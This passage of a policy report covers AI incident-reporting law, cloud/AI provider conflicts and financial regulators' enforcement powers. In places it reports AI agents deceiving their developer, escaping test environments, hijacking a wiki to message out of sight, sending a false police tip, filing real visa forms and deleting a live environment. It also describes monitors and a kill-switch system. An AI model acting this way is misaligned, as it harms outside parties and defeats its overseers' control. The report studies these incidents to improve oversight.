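An official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena had reached a more tentative view in July. They said that the agents may have deceived OpenAI and that the evaluation was not designed to produce an attack on a real company, but that it would be hard to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. They object that the law makes reporting depend on such judgments, when officials would often need a report to make them.

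OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad federal requirement for AI developers to disclose such incidents.

**The EU.** OpenAI notified the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, which may have brought the incident within the Act. The argument for a duty to report would have been weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone.

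Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the office found the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient and asked for more about OpenAI's attack and a similar incident at Anthropic. Voluntary notice therefore gave the office a starting point, but little certainty about what details it would get.

### When the developer does not notice

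A reporting deadline that runs from awareness doesn't start until someone notices the incident. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for about two months and used it to exchange messages, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported without undue delay.

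Anthropic had a similar gap when one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Anthropic might have met a 15-day limit that ran from discovery, even though the police had had the false tip for more than two months. Deadlines need to come with duties to monitor models and keep records, or a developer that monitors less carefully will have fewer incidents to report.

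### Reporting near misses

The US government has begun to define the incidents that existing laws leave out. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on training and testing advanced AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance describes a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is harmed. A control near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

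Another of Anthropic's test models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and submitted 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. The episode looks like a control incident under the guidance but would be hard to fit into the definitions in the AI Act or SB 53.

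*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting laws go further and require reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and rules on what data developers must keep. The strongest reason for this is that an authority could spot the same weakness at several developers before it caused an accident at any of them.

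The main difficulty is the number of incidents. A developer running thousands of agents might block many small violations in a day, and a separate report on each would make the important ones hard to find. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, and submit them periodically where speed is unnecessary. A developer could report a successful escape at once and give quarterly totals for blocked attempts, with details of any new kind of behaviour. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a channel for regular reporting exists.

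Financial authorities would not need all of this. A blocked escape during training matters to them if it reveals a weakness in servers that banks also rent, or in a model that banks already use. Otherwise, the report should go to the AI regulator.

### One report or several

Some incidents would trigger several reporting duties at once. Suppose an AI agent being tested at an integrated provider broke into servers that the company rents to banks and copied payment records. EU banks would have to tell their national authorities. The provider would report to the UK financial regulators and affected UK firms. If the UK cyber bill were in force, the provider would also have to tell its regulator under the bill and the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Office might expect a report within five days. Much of the information for these reports would come from the same engineers, who would also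 be trying to contain the attack.

The EU has reduced some duplicate reporting for high-risk AI systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), where a sectoral law already requires incident reports, companies report most incidents only under that law, but they must still report breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This rule is in Article 73, so it doesn't remove a frontier developer's separate reporting duty under Article 55.

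A single report for everything would also create problems. A bank supervisor needs to know which payments stopped and when they will resume, while the AI Office needs to know which model was involved, what it did and which safeguards failed. A developer that had to report all of this within four hours would be guessing at much of it, but if it reported after five days, the bank supervisor would learn of a payments failure after it was over.

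Confidentiality is a harder problem. Hoefer points out that a candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. If a developer expects five authorities to read its report, its lawyers may write for the one most likely to punish it. That would add to any commercial motive the company has to say little.

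Lawmakers have tried to reassure companies about reporting incidents. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. California exempts critical safety incident reports from its public records law. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to developers that report early and honestly. This protection should cover only the act of reporting, because otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a failure by reporting it quickly.

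Authorities can already pass on some reports:

| Original report | Who else may receive information | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | The European Supervisory Authorities and the ECB, which can alert other authorities | The incident must be relevant to the authority that receives the alert |
| UK critical third party rules | The European Supervisory Authorities, under a memorandum of understanding | The information must concern the oversight of critical suppliers |
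| UK cyber bill | Authorities abroad, and sometimes the public | A likely significant impact in the other country, or a public interest in disclosure |
| EU AI Act | Countries outside the EU | An agreement to protect confidentiality |
| SB 53 | The Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets and security |

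SB 53's conditions are in the California Business and Professions Code, and Arnold and Llerena identify the AI Act's provision as Article 78(5). They also warn that some state laws restrict the sharing of companies' assessments of their internal AI use. A state agency could then have evidence of a national security risk that it had no power to address and could not pass to the federal government.

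None of these routes seems to guarantee that a report to the AI Office will reach the financial authorities, whose registers could help show which banks rely on the affected model.

The most practical answer is a short first notice shared among the authorities, followed by separate reports with the details each authority requires under its own law and deadlines. The notice would state when the incident began, which service and model version it involved, who was known to be affected and whom to contact. In the 40-bank outage, one notice from the developer could spare 25 EU banks from guessing at the cause in their first reports. In the Hugging Face case, a notice that named GPT-5.6 Sol would have let financial supervisors ask whether any bank was using it for essential work.

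A shared notice would work only if the law allowed the first recipient to forward it without asking the company's permission each time. The forwarding rules could avoid disclosing trade secrets and unrepaired software flaws by limiting the notice to basic facts. They would also have to name the authority responsible for forwarding it, since five authorities receiving the same report could each assume that another had warned the banks.

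## Conflicts between developing models and hosting customers

A cloud provider that also develops AI models competes with some of its hosting customers and shares its machines with all of them. Its interests can therefore conflict with theirs over scarce chips, the treatment of rival developers, AI agents that run the cloud, decisions to halt a model, and disclosure. UK regulators can ask Google Cloud how it would restore a bank's servers after a fire. They might also ask how it allocates chips during normal operations when the bank and Google's own researchers want the same ones.

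The evidence for these conflicts is uneven. Microsoft has told investors how it divides its chips, and US officials have documented the rights that cloud companies hold over the developers they host. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether an AI agent caused a disruption. For banks, the conflicts over halting a model and disclosing incidents are still hypothetical, although events at AI developers in 2026 show how they could arise. There appears to be no public case of a bank losing an essential service because of any of the five conflicts.

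### Scarce chips

An integrated provider can use a GPU to train its next model, run its own products or serve a paying customer. When it has too few GPUs for all three, it has to choose. Renting them out brings in money now, but a better model may win it a much larger market later.

Microsoft has been unusually open about how it allocates GPUs. On an earnings call in January 2026, its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new GPUs went first to its own Copilot products and to research, and that Azure's customers got the remainder. Azure's revenue grew by 39% in the quarter she was reporting. Hood said growth would have exceeded 40% if Azure had received all the GPUs that Microsoft installed in the second half of 2025. Her remarks confirm the conflict, but they don't show that Microsoft took back machines a customer was already using. The conflict is more likely to hurt customers that want to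 expand and have to wait.

Safety work also needs chips. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A training run on 10,000 GPUs might need the equivalent of 2,000 more. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for this, but a company short of chips would still have to take them from other uses.

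Existing rules address the conflict only indirectly. Under UK guidance, a designated supplier should plan for peak demand on its systemic services, and the EU's lead overseer can examine whether services stay available. Neither regime sets priorities between a bank and the supplier's own laboratory.

A capacity guarantee could set the order in which a provider cuts computing use during a shortage. Suppose a provider has 100,000 GPUs and loses 30,000 in a power failure. It could cut every use by 30%, or it could stop its own work before reducing customers' capacity.

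| Use | Before the failure | Equal cuts | Own work stops first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and model services for customers | 70,000 | 49,000 | 70,000 |
| The provider's own consumer products | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| Training the next model | 20,000 | 14,000 | 0 |

Engineers can save a training run and resume it later, but a bank cannot leave payments unscreened for a week. An integrated provider that promised to pause training and give customers the chips during a shortage could protect them better than a pure hosting company whose machines were all rented out. The promise would need testing, because the training chips may be in a country where a bank's data cannot lawfully go, or engineers may need days to reconfigure them.

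### Hosting a rival

Anthropic runs Claude on servers that belong to Amazon and Google, which both sell models of their own. A host can learn about a competitor's business without reading its data. For example, if Anthropic doubles the number of chips it rents to answer customers, the host can tell from the bill that demand for Claude is rising. The host could also raise its prices or end the contract.

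The best evidence on these relationships comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which used its power to demand confidential documents. Its staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and FTC staff noted that all three cloud companies also develop AI models. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) reports that the cloud companies gained shares in the developers, rights to some of their revenue, and certain rights to be consulted, exercise control and exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud.

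FTC staff identified three ways the partnerships could affect competition: they could make it harder for other companies to obtain computing resources and engineers, make it costlier for the developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked. The staff made no finding of illegal conduct, so their report shows that the cloud companies could disadvantage a rival, but not that any of them did.

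The partnerships also give hosts reasons to treat developers well. If Amazon cut off Anthropic, it would lose a very large customer and damage its own investment. Developers now have more choice of hosts. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing in October 2025, and Anthropic uses several hosts. Moving that much work would still take time, so a sudden termination could leave Claude short of capacity for months.

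Hosts can also favour their own products in less obvious ways. In a UK case about ordinary software, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) objected that Microsoft encouraged customers to run Windows Server on Azure instead of on competing clouds, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. The CMA's inquiry found that Microsoft's licensing practices made Amazon and Google less competitive as cloud suppliers, as National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market* reported. Microsoft rejected the findings. The same method would work with AI. For example, Google could keep Claude in its catalogue but sell Gemini at a discount to banks that already rent its servers.

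Access can also end abruptly when a supplier and its customer compete. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. That dispute concerned a model service rather than cloud hosting, and no comparable case of a cloud company cutting off a rival developer is publicly known.

The most relevant existing rule is Article 6(2) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper may not compete with its business users by using non-public data that they generate on its platform. Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds must comply by June 2027. The Act does not currently cover Google's cloud, even though Google hosts Anthropic and competes with it.

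An information barrier would apply the same idea inside the company. Staff who could see Anthropic's usage would have no part in planning or pricing Gemini, and an auditor would check the records of who had opened which files. The barrier would be weak at the top, because the chief executive is responsible for both businesses. It also would not address price or termination. A contract could cover both by requiring published prices and a notice period long enough for banks using Claude on Google Cloud to move.

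### AI agents that operate the cloud

Cloud companies increasingly use AI agents to write and repair the software that runs their data centres. A company that also sells such agents has a commercial reason to use them widely, because its own use advertises the product. It also has a reason to blame something else when an agent goes wrong.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two disruptions at AWS in recent months, according to GeekWire. The longer one lasted 13 hours in December 2025, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, an agent Amazon sells to programmers, fix a problem, and that it chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee who called the outages "small but entirely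 foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It blamed "user error", specifically an access role with the wrong permissions, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption was limited to one of the company's 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customer had contacted Amazon about it. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

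The two accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon denied that AI was the cause but not that an engineer had been using an AI tool. Either narrower permissions or a safer choice of repair by the agent would have prevented the damage. A regulator would want to know about both failures, since fixing the permissions does not explain why the agent chose that repair. On the alleged second event, outsiders have only an unnamed employee's claim and the company's denial.

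A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal briefing had described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", linked partly to changes made with AI assistance. In its second correction, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS.

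These cases are weak evidence of danger to banks, because Cost Explorer is not a payment system and the far more serious AWS outage of October 2025 came from a fault in conventional automation. The cases are better evidence about incentives. According to Engadget, Amazon's leaders had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and were tracking adoption closely. An engineer under pressure to use a tool may give it work that it should not do alone.

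The UK duty to test and approve changes to a systemic service applies whether a person or an agent makes the change. A designated supplier could strengthen its checks in three ways:

- give each agent access to one region at a time, so that a mistake cannot spread to the others;
- require a person who did not assign the task to approve any deletion;
- exempt the teams that run systemic services from targets for AI use.

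Separating the two businesses would not help much here, because a hosting company with no models of its own could buy the same agent from Anthropic or OpenAI and give it the same excessive permissions.

### Halting a model that customers rely on

A developer that finds a dangerous fault in a model may need to shut it down at once, even though a bank that uses the model to screen payments needs it to keep running. The developer also loses sales while the model is off. If a developer that also hosts customers uses the model to help run its data centres, shutting it down could also disrupt hosting customers who never bought the model.

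OpenAI's pause in September 2026 shows how a developer can halt research without interrupting customers. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a gap in the filters around its test environment and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and staff stepped in three minutes later, but they took about another two and a half hours to end the training run, according to the Beijing News (2026). OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any other use that let them operate tools. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. ChatGPT and the public API kept running, according to Beijing Business Today (2026).

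The pause therefore delayed OpenAI's research but did not interrupt service to any bank. Anthropic responded similarly to its own incidents over the summer. It paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, Beijing Business Today reported, and its public products were unaffected.

OpenAI has since built a faster way to stop research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks jobs on the company's research machines and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks the job's permission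 and refuses the request. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the machines briefly store recent permissions.

The new system's 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitor decides to stop the job, and that decision may take longer than carrying it out. The system therefore would not necessarily have cut September's two and a half hours to 35 seconds.

Control Room also refuses every request if it breaks down or someone tampers with it. That is a sensible design for research, where an unnecessary stop wastes some time. If a developer used it for a model that screens payments at 40 banks, a fault in the stopping system would cause an outage at all 40. A system that allowed requests after a fault would keep the banks running but might leave nobody able to stop a dangerous model. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its customer services run on a more centralised system with separate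 arrangements for taking a model down.

No developer is known to have halted a model on safety grounds while banks depended on it for essential work. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 comes closest, but the US government ordered it. In November, a British MP asked a question that referred to a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next model (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister's answer did not confirm the decision, and delaying a new model does not stop customers from using an older one.

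The conflict may soon arise in practice. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. UK financial rules address the customer's side of the problem by requiring a designated supplier to plan for the orderly end of a systemic service.

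A developer could reduce the conflict by agreeing with regulators beforehand to stop in stages:

1. Cut off the model's access to tools and the internet, but let it keep answering simple requests.
2. Move customers to an earlier version that they have already tested.
3. Stop the service completely, and tell customers and financial authorities at the same moment.

The first stage might be enough in many cases. A fraud model that only labels payments as safe or suspicious does not need to browse the internet, so a bank could keep using it while the developer investigated an agent that had misused its tools. The developer must be free to go straight to the third stage if the danger is great. Staff whose pay depends on sales should not make that decision alone. Stopping a service that earns £10 million a day would lose £70 million in a week, and that loss would be certain while the danger might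 still be uncertain.

### Disclosing an incident

After an incident, customers want to know quickly whether it affected them. The developer may worry that a full account will scare buyers, help a plaintiff or reveal an unreleased model. An integrated provider also worries that news of an escaped agent could drive away customers who only rent its servers.

Outsiders often depend on the developer's honesty. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had escaped a badly configured test environment. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Beijing Business Today. Meta also disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system, and attributed the access to an error by an independent testing company. These cases show that developers sometimes disclose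 bad news, but the two companies might never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet.

The Amazon dispute shows the commercial pressure more plainly. Quinn (2026) argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that the company had moved from "informing" to "coping". Quinn often criticises AWS, and a company may fairly correct what it thinks is a false report. But Amazon wrote the only detailed official account of a failure that involved its own product, published it after the Financial Times story, and the public has no independent investigation to compare it with.

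An integrated provider can have reporting duties under both financial rules and AI laws, and the same event may concern both a hosting customer and a research secret. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* usefully proposes separate security duties for companies that develop models, companies that host and run them, and companies that offer them to users. Under that approach, an integrated provider would have to meet the duties of every role it performs, and could not cite its research interests as a reason to tell hosting customers less.

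A developer that also hosts customers could split its incident report into two parts. If a test agent got into servers that hold a bank's records, the hosting business would tell the bank within hours which machines the agent had reached and what it had copied. The laboratory would send the AI regulator a confidential account of the model and how the agent got in. The bank would not need the second part to protect its customers, and publishing the method too early could help other attackers.

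### Where the competition authorities stand

Competition authorities have done most of the official work on these conflicts. They are mainly concerned with fair access and prices, and have examined chips and rival developers more closely than AI agents or emergency stops.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ended its investigation of cloud services on 31 July 2025. The inquiry recommended that the CMA consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on how they treat customers (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*). The recommendation left out Google Cloud, though the CMA said it would keep other providers under review (Data Centre Review, *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe*, 2025). The CMA thought AI had so far had little influence on cloud competition but expected that influence to grow, particularly because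 cloud companies and model developers work so closely together (City AM, *Big tech hits back as CMA flags 'harmful' cloud dominance*).

The CMA did not follow the recommendation. On 31 March 2026 it announced that it would launch a status investigation into Microsoft's business software, but not into Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud infrastructure. Macfarlanes, a law firm, called this a surprise. Steptoe explains that the two companies instead offered voluntary commitments to reduce the fees for moving data out, make switching easier and help their clouds work with others. Tech Policy Press notes that the commitments are not binding. They could help a bank that wants to leave AWS, but they do not cover how Amazon divides its chips or what it may learn from a rival's usage.

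The European Commission opened three investigations under the Digital Markets Act on 18 November 2025. Two concerned whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers, and the third whether the Act suits cloud computing (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). The Act had not applied to cloud companies because its thresholds count individual users, who are hard to identify when a cloud's customers are mostly businesses. The Commission can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation, and it did so on 8 December 2026.

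In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, the European Commission gives the two companies six months to comply. The Commission found that proprietary technical features make it hard for businesses to leave AWS and Azure, and that heavy investment in AI services reinforces this dependence. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that the companies will have to let customers switch between software services on their clouds and move their data continuously. But few of the Act's other articles were written with cloud computing in mind, and a third investigation, into whether the Act can deal with the sector's problems, is still open.

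**The United States.** The FTC's report imposed no duties, and Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) observes that its influence has been uncertain since the change of administration in January 2025. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) supported the report only in part, and Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later. The report remains the most detailed official account of the partnerships, but it describes terms that the companies have since renegotiated.

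### How far to separate the two businesses

Regulators or legislators could respond with anything from a contract term to a forced sale. The table compares four remedies.

| Remedy | Scarce chips | Rival developers | AI agents | Halting a model | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity guarantees | Protect customers, if someone tests them | Protect a rival's existing capacity | No effect | No effect | No effect |
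| Information barriers | No effect | Limit misuse of data, but not prices or termination | No effect | No effect | Could slow warnings between teams |
| Separate legal entities | Help if the hosting company controls its own chips | Help if its board must treat customers equally | Little effect | Little effect | Hosting company can report for itself |
| Full separation | Ends the in-house claim, but not the shortage | Ends the conflict, unless investments remain | Little effect | Developer still has to choose | Host no longer has a laboratory to protect |

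A separate legal entity achieves little if it exists only on paper. Google Cloud EMEA Limited, which the EU and the UK have both designated, is already a separate company, but Google can still decide at group level how to allocate its chips. Britain tried stronger separation in telecoms. Under a 2017 agreement with the regulator Ofcom, BT made Openreach, which runs its network, a legally separate company with its own board and a duty to treat all customers equally. BT's rivals depend on that network, much as Anthropic depends on Google's servers. A cloud company on this model would hold its own chips and sell them to Google DeepMind on the same terms it offered Anthropic.

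To be sure of a fair share of capacity, a bank would need a capacity guarantee as well as equal terms. If DeepMind and Anthropic could each outbid every bank, the hosting company might offer all of them the same terms and still sell nearly all its capacity to the two developers.

Full separation would put a company's cloud and AI development businesses under different owners. This would remove Google's reason to favour Gemini over Claude when it rents out servers. However, Microsoft and OpenAI have always been separate companies, and the FTC still found revenue sharing and control rights between them. A split would also have to limit investments and exclusive contracts, or the same conflict could arise through a partnership.

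Splitting the laboratory from the cloud business could have large drawbacks, starting with the loss of shared security. When one team protects both the laboratory and the data centres, it can respond to an attack on either by checking the other. Suppose that team has 1,000 specialists, and after a split each business needs 700. The two companies would have to find another 400 people in a field that is already short of them, and they would need a contract before they could share what they saw. A combined company can also use its laboratory's newest models to search its cloud software for flaws before attackers have anything comparable. A separate hosting company could buy that help, but perhaps later. However, a split would put a firmer boundary between experimental agents and the servers that banks rent.

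Second, separating the laboratory from the hosting business would make investment riskier. An integrated provider can build a data centre for training and rent it to customers when its own needs fall, which makes building early less risky. Its hosting income can also support the laboratory through a bad year. A laboratory on its own would have to sign long leases, as Anthropic has, while its customers remained free to leave. Banks could end up replacing a supplier that has a conflict of interest with one that has weaker finances.

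Separation would also remove the spare capacity in the chip example. The laboratory would have no reason to stop training when the hosting company lost 30,000 GPUs, unless the hosting company had paid for the right to interrupt it. Engineers would have to divide networks, access systems and software that the two businesses had shared for years, while banks were still running payments on them.

For financial stability, the cheaper measures are the better place to start. A tested capacity guarantee directly addresses what a bank stands to lose in a shortage, and limiting agents' permissions costs far less than setting up a new company. The case for separate entities would strengthen if audits showed that a provider had broken its guarantees or misused a rival's data. The present record does not support full separation, which would require evidence of lasting harm that neither measure could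 prevent.

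## Whether financial regulators can make these companies act

A capacity guarantee protects banks only if somebody can make the supplier honour it. The EU's lead overseer can penalise a supplier that withholds information, but can only recommend changes to its services. UK regulators can order a change but cannot fine a supplier that disobeys.

Suppose Google Cloud plans to retire a version of Gemini that 80 banks in the EU and the UK use to screen payments. The authorities want Google Cloud to keep that version running for another six months while the banks test its replacement.

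### What the EU overseer can demand

The overseer would first have to find out what Google had planned. The text of DORA on EUR-Lex lets it request information by simple request or by formal decision. Google may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. It must comply with a formal decision, though it can challenge the decision before the ESAs' Board of Appeal and the Court of Justice. The overseer can also examine records and summon company representatives to explain them. During an inspection, it can enter premises and seal files.

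Within three months of finishing an investigation or inspection, the overseer adopts recommendations. These can cover contract terms, subcontracting and how a supplier rolls out updates, so the overseer could probably recommend that Google keep an old version of Gemini available. Google would first have 30 days to show how this might affect customers outside finance, for example by tying up chips that hospitals needed.

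After receiving the recommendation, Google would have 60 days to say it would comply or explain why not. If Google gave no answer or a poor explanation, the overseer would normally have to name it publicly and describe the failure. National authorities would also tell banks about the risk, and the banks would have to take it into account.

This gives the authorities some indirect leverage, because their sanctions against banks are stronger. DLA Piper (2025) found that maximum national penalties for breaching DORA ranged from 5% of annual turnover in Spain to 10% in Sweden. But a bank cannot make Google keep a model. It can only complain or prepare to leave. A threat to leave would be stronger if all 80 banks made it together.

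The procedure is also slow for a product that changes every few months. If the overseer took three months to adopt its recommendation and Google took 60 days to answer, Google might have withdrawn the version under review before the authorities could do anything more.

### The daily penalty

DORA's financial penalty applies when a supplier withholds information, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. Refusing a recommendation does not trigger the penalty. Google could therefore face a penalty for hiding its plan to retire the model, but not for carrying out the plan and truthfully reporting that it had done nothing about the recommendation.

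The overseer must give the supplier at least 30 days to comply and hear its side. It then sets a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year. The penalty runs until the supplier complies, for no more than six months. For a supplier with a turnover of $400 billion a year, the maximum works out as follows:

$400 billion ÷ 365 ≈ $1.096 billion a day

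1% × $1.096 billion ≈ $11 million a day

$10.96 million × 182 days ≈ $2 billion

The maximum penalty is about 0.5 per cent of the supplier's annual turnover. DORA does not specify whether the overseer could then make a new demand and begin a new penalty period.

It is also unclear whose turnover counts. Article 35 refers to the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider", and for Google, the company on the list is Google Cloud EMEA Limited. The table uses illustrative turnovers to show how much the answer matters.

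| Turnover that counts | Maximum per day | Maximum over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group, $400 billion | $11 million | $2 billion |
| Designated unit, $40 billion | $1.1 million | $200 million |
| Designated unit, $5 billion | $137,000 | $25 million |

The wording seems to favour the narrower reading, because lawmakers said explicitly in the designation criteria when they wanted the ESAs to look at a whole group. But that reading would treat similar companies very differently. *ESAs publish first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, by Huertas and Schmidt, reproduces the list, which includes parent companies such as IBM and Accenture plc alongside subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. IBM's penalty would reflect its worldwide business, while Microsoft's would reflect only that of an Irish unit. The Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the point.

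Fast-growing AI developers would also benefit because the penalty is based on the previous year's turnover. If a designated developer's sales rose from $5 billion to $50 billion in a year, its maximum penalty would still be $137,000 a day, about 0.1% of its current daily sales. A company that had spent $1 billion training a model might well pay $25 million to avoid handing over details of it, but would be much less likely to pay $2 billion.

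### Orders without fines in the UK

The UK regulators could go further in the Gemini example if they treated the model as a systemic service. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, each regulator can direct a designated supplier to do or stop doing something if this would advance the regulator's objectives, so they could order Google Cloud to keep the old version running. The order could take effect immediately if the regulator reasonably thought that necessary, although Google could challenge it before a tribunal.

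The Act also removes one reason for a supplier to resist. If a regulator gives a direction to reduce a threat to financial stability, the supplier and its staff are immune from claims for damages over what they do to comply. If such a direction required Google Cloud to take chips from an advertising company to keep Gemini running for banks, the company could not win damages from Google in a British court unless Google had acted in bad faith or breached human rights law. An American court might decide differently.

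The regulators can demand documents from a supplier, appoint investigators and seek a warrant to enter its premises. They can also commission a skilled-person review, a report by an outside expert. For a model service, that expert might be a specialist in AI testing.

Pinsent Masons points out that one of these information duties, to be open with the regulators (the sixth fundamental rule), covers everything a designated supplier provides, not just its systemic services. Google Cloud might therefore have to tell the regulators about a serious problem with Gemini even if they had not classed it as systemic.

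The regulators have weaker powers to punish suppliers than to direct them. If a supplier breaks the rules or ignores a direction, the regulators can publish a statement saying so, or a notice that limits or bans its services to financial firms. The Act's chapter on critical third parties gives them no power to fine a supplier. Elsewhere, the Act lets some people sue for damages when a firm breaks the regulators' rules, but this chapter excludes that right. A bank could still sue Google for breach of contract.

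The regulators must consult one another before they use any of these powers. The FCA proposed to enforce the regime where "appropriate and proportionate", according to Linklaters' *FCA outlines its approach to enforcing critical third party regime*. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) describes the FCA's final enforcement policy as the same in substance as its own, so one regulator should not be much more lenient with a supplier than another.

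| Power | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes, including from companies in the same group |
| Order a supplier to change its service | No, only recommend | Yes |
| Impose a financial penalty on it | Yes, for withholding information, obstruction or not reporting back | No |
| Criticise it publicly | Yes, if it does not answer a recommendation or explains itself poorly | Yes, for any breach |
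| Stop financial firms from using it | Yes, through national authorities and as a last resort | Yes, unless this would threaten financial stability |

### Why a ban is hard to use

The strongest sanction in both regimes is to cut the supplier off from its financial customers. In the EU, national authorities can make banks stop using a service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, or end the contract. They must first warn a bank that has not addressed the risk and give it time to carry out its exit plan. They must also consider whether the suspension would endanger the bank's operations.

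Some arithmetic shows why they would hesitate. Suppose 60 of a country's 100 banks run their payments on one cloud, and inspectors find a flaw in its backup system. They put the chance that the flaw will cause a day-long outage in the next year at 2%. The expected loss for each bank is:

0.02 × 24 hours ≈ 29 minutes

Banks can take months or years to leave a cloud. If the authorities suspended the service before the banks were ready, even one lost day would cost 50 times the flaw's expected cost. This comparison leaves out the panic an outage could spread, but a suspension would make an outage certain.

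UK law makes this problem a legal limit on bans. The Treasury can designate a supplier only if a failure of its services could threaten financial stability, and the regulators can issue a ban only if they are satisfied that the ban will not threaten that stability. If most banks depend on a supplier's cloud, the facts that justified designation would normally rule out a sudden, complete ban, and the supplier would know this.

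Narrower restrictions are more credible. A notice under *Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties* of the Act can stop firms from signing new contracts while existing ones continue. The regulators can also vary the restrictions by service and firm. They might let banks keep their payments on Google Cloud but bar them from moving more fraud screening to Gemini until Google agreed to keep old model versions available for longer. Payments would continue, but Google would lose sales in a market where it wanted to grow.

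A ban on a model service could be more realistic than a ban on a cloud service if banks had already tested a replacement model and its developer had the capacity to serve them. The authorities would therefore have more leverage over AI developers if they first made sure that banks could switch to another developer's model.

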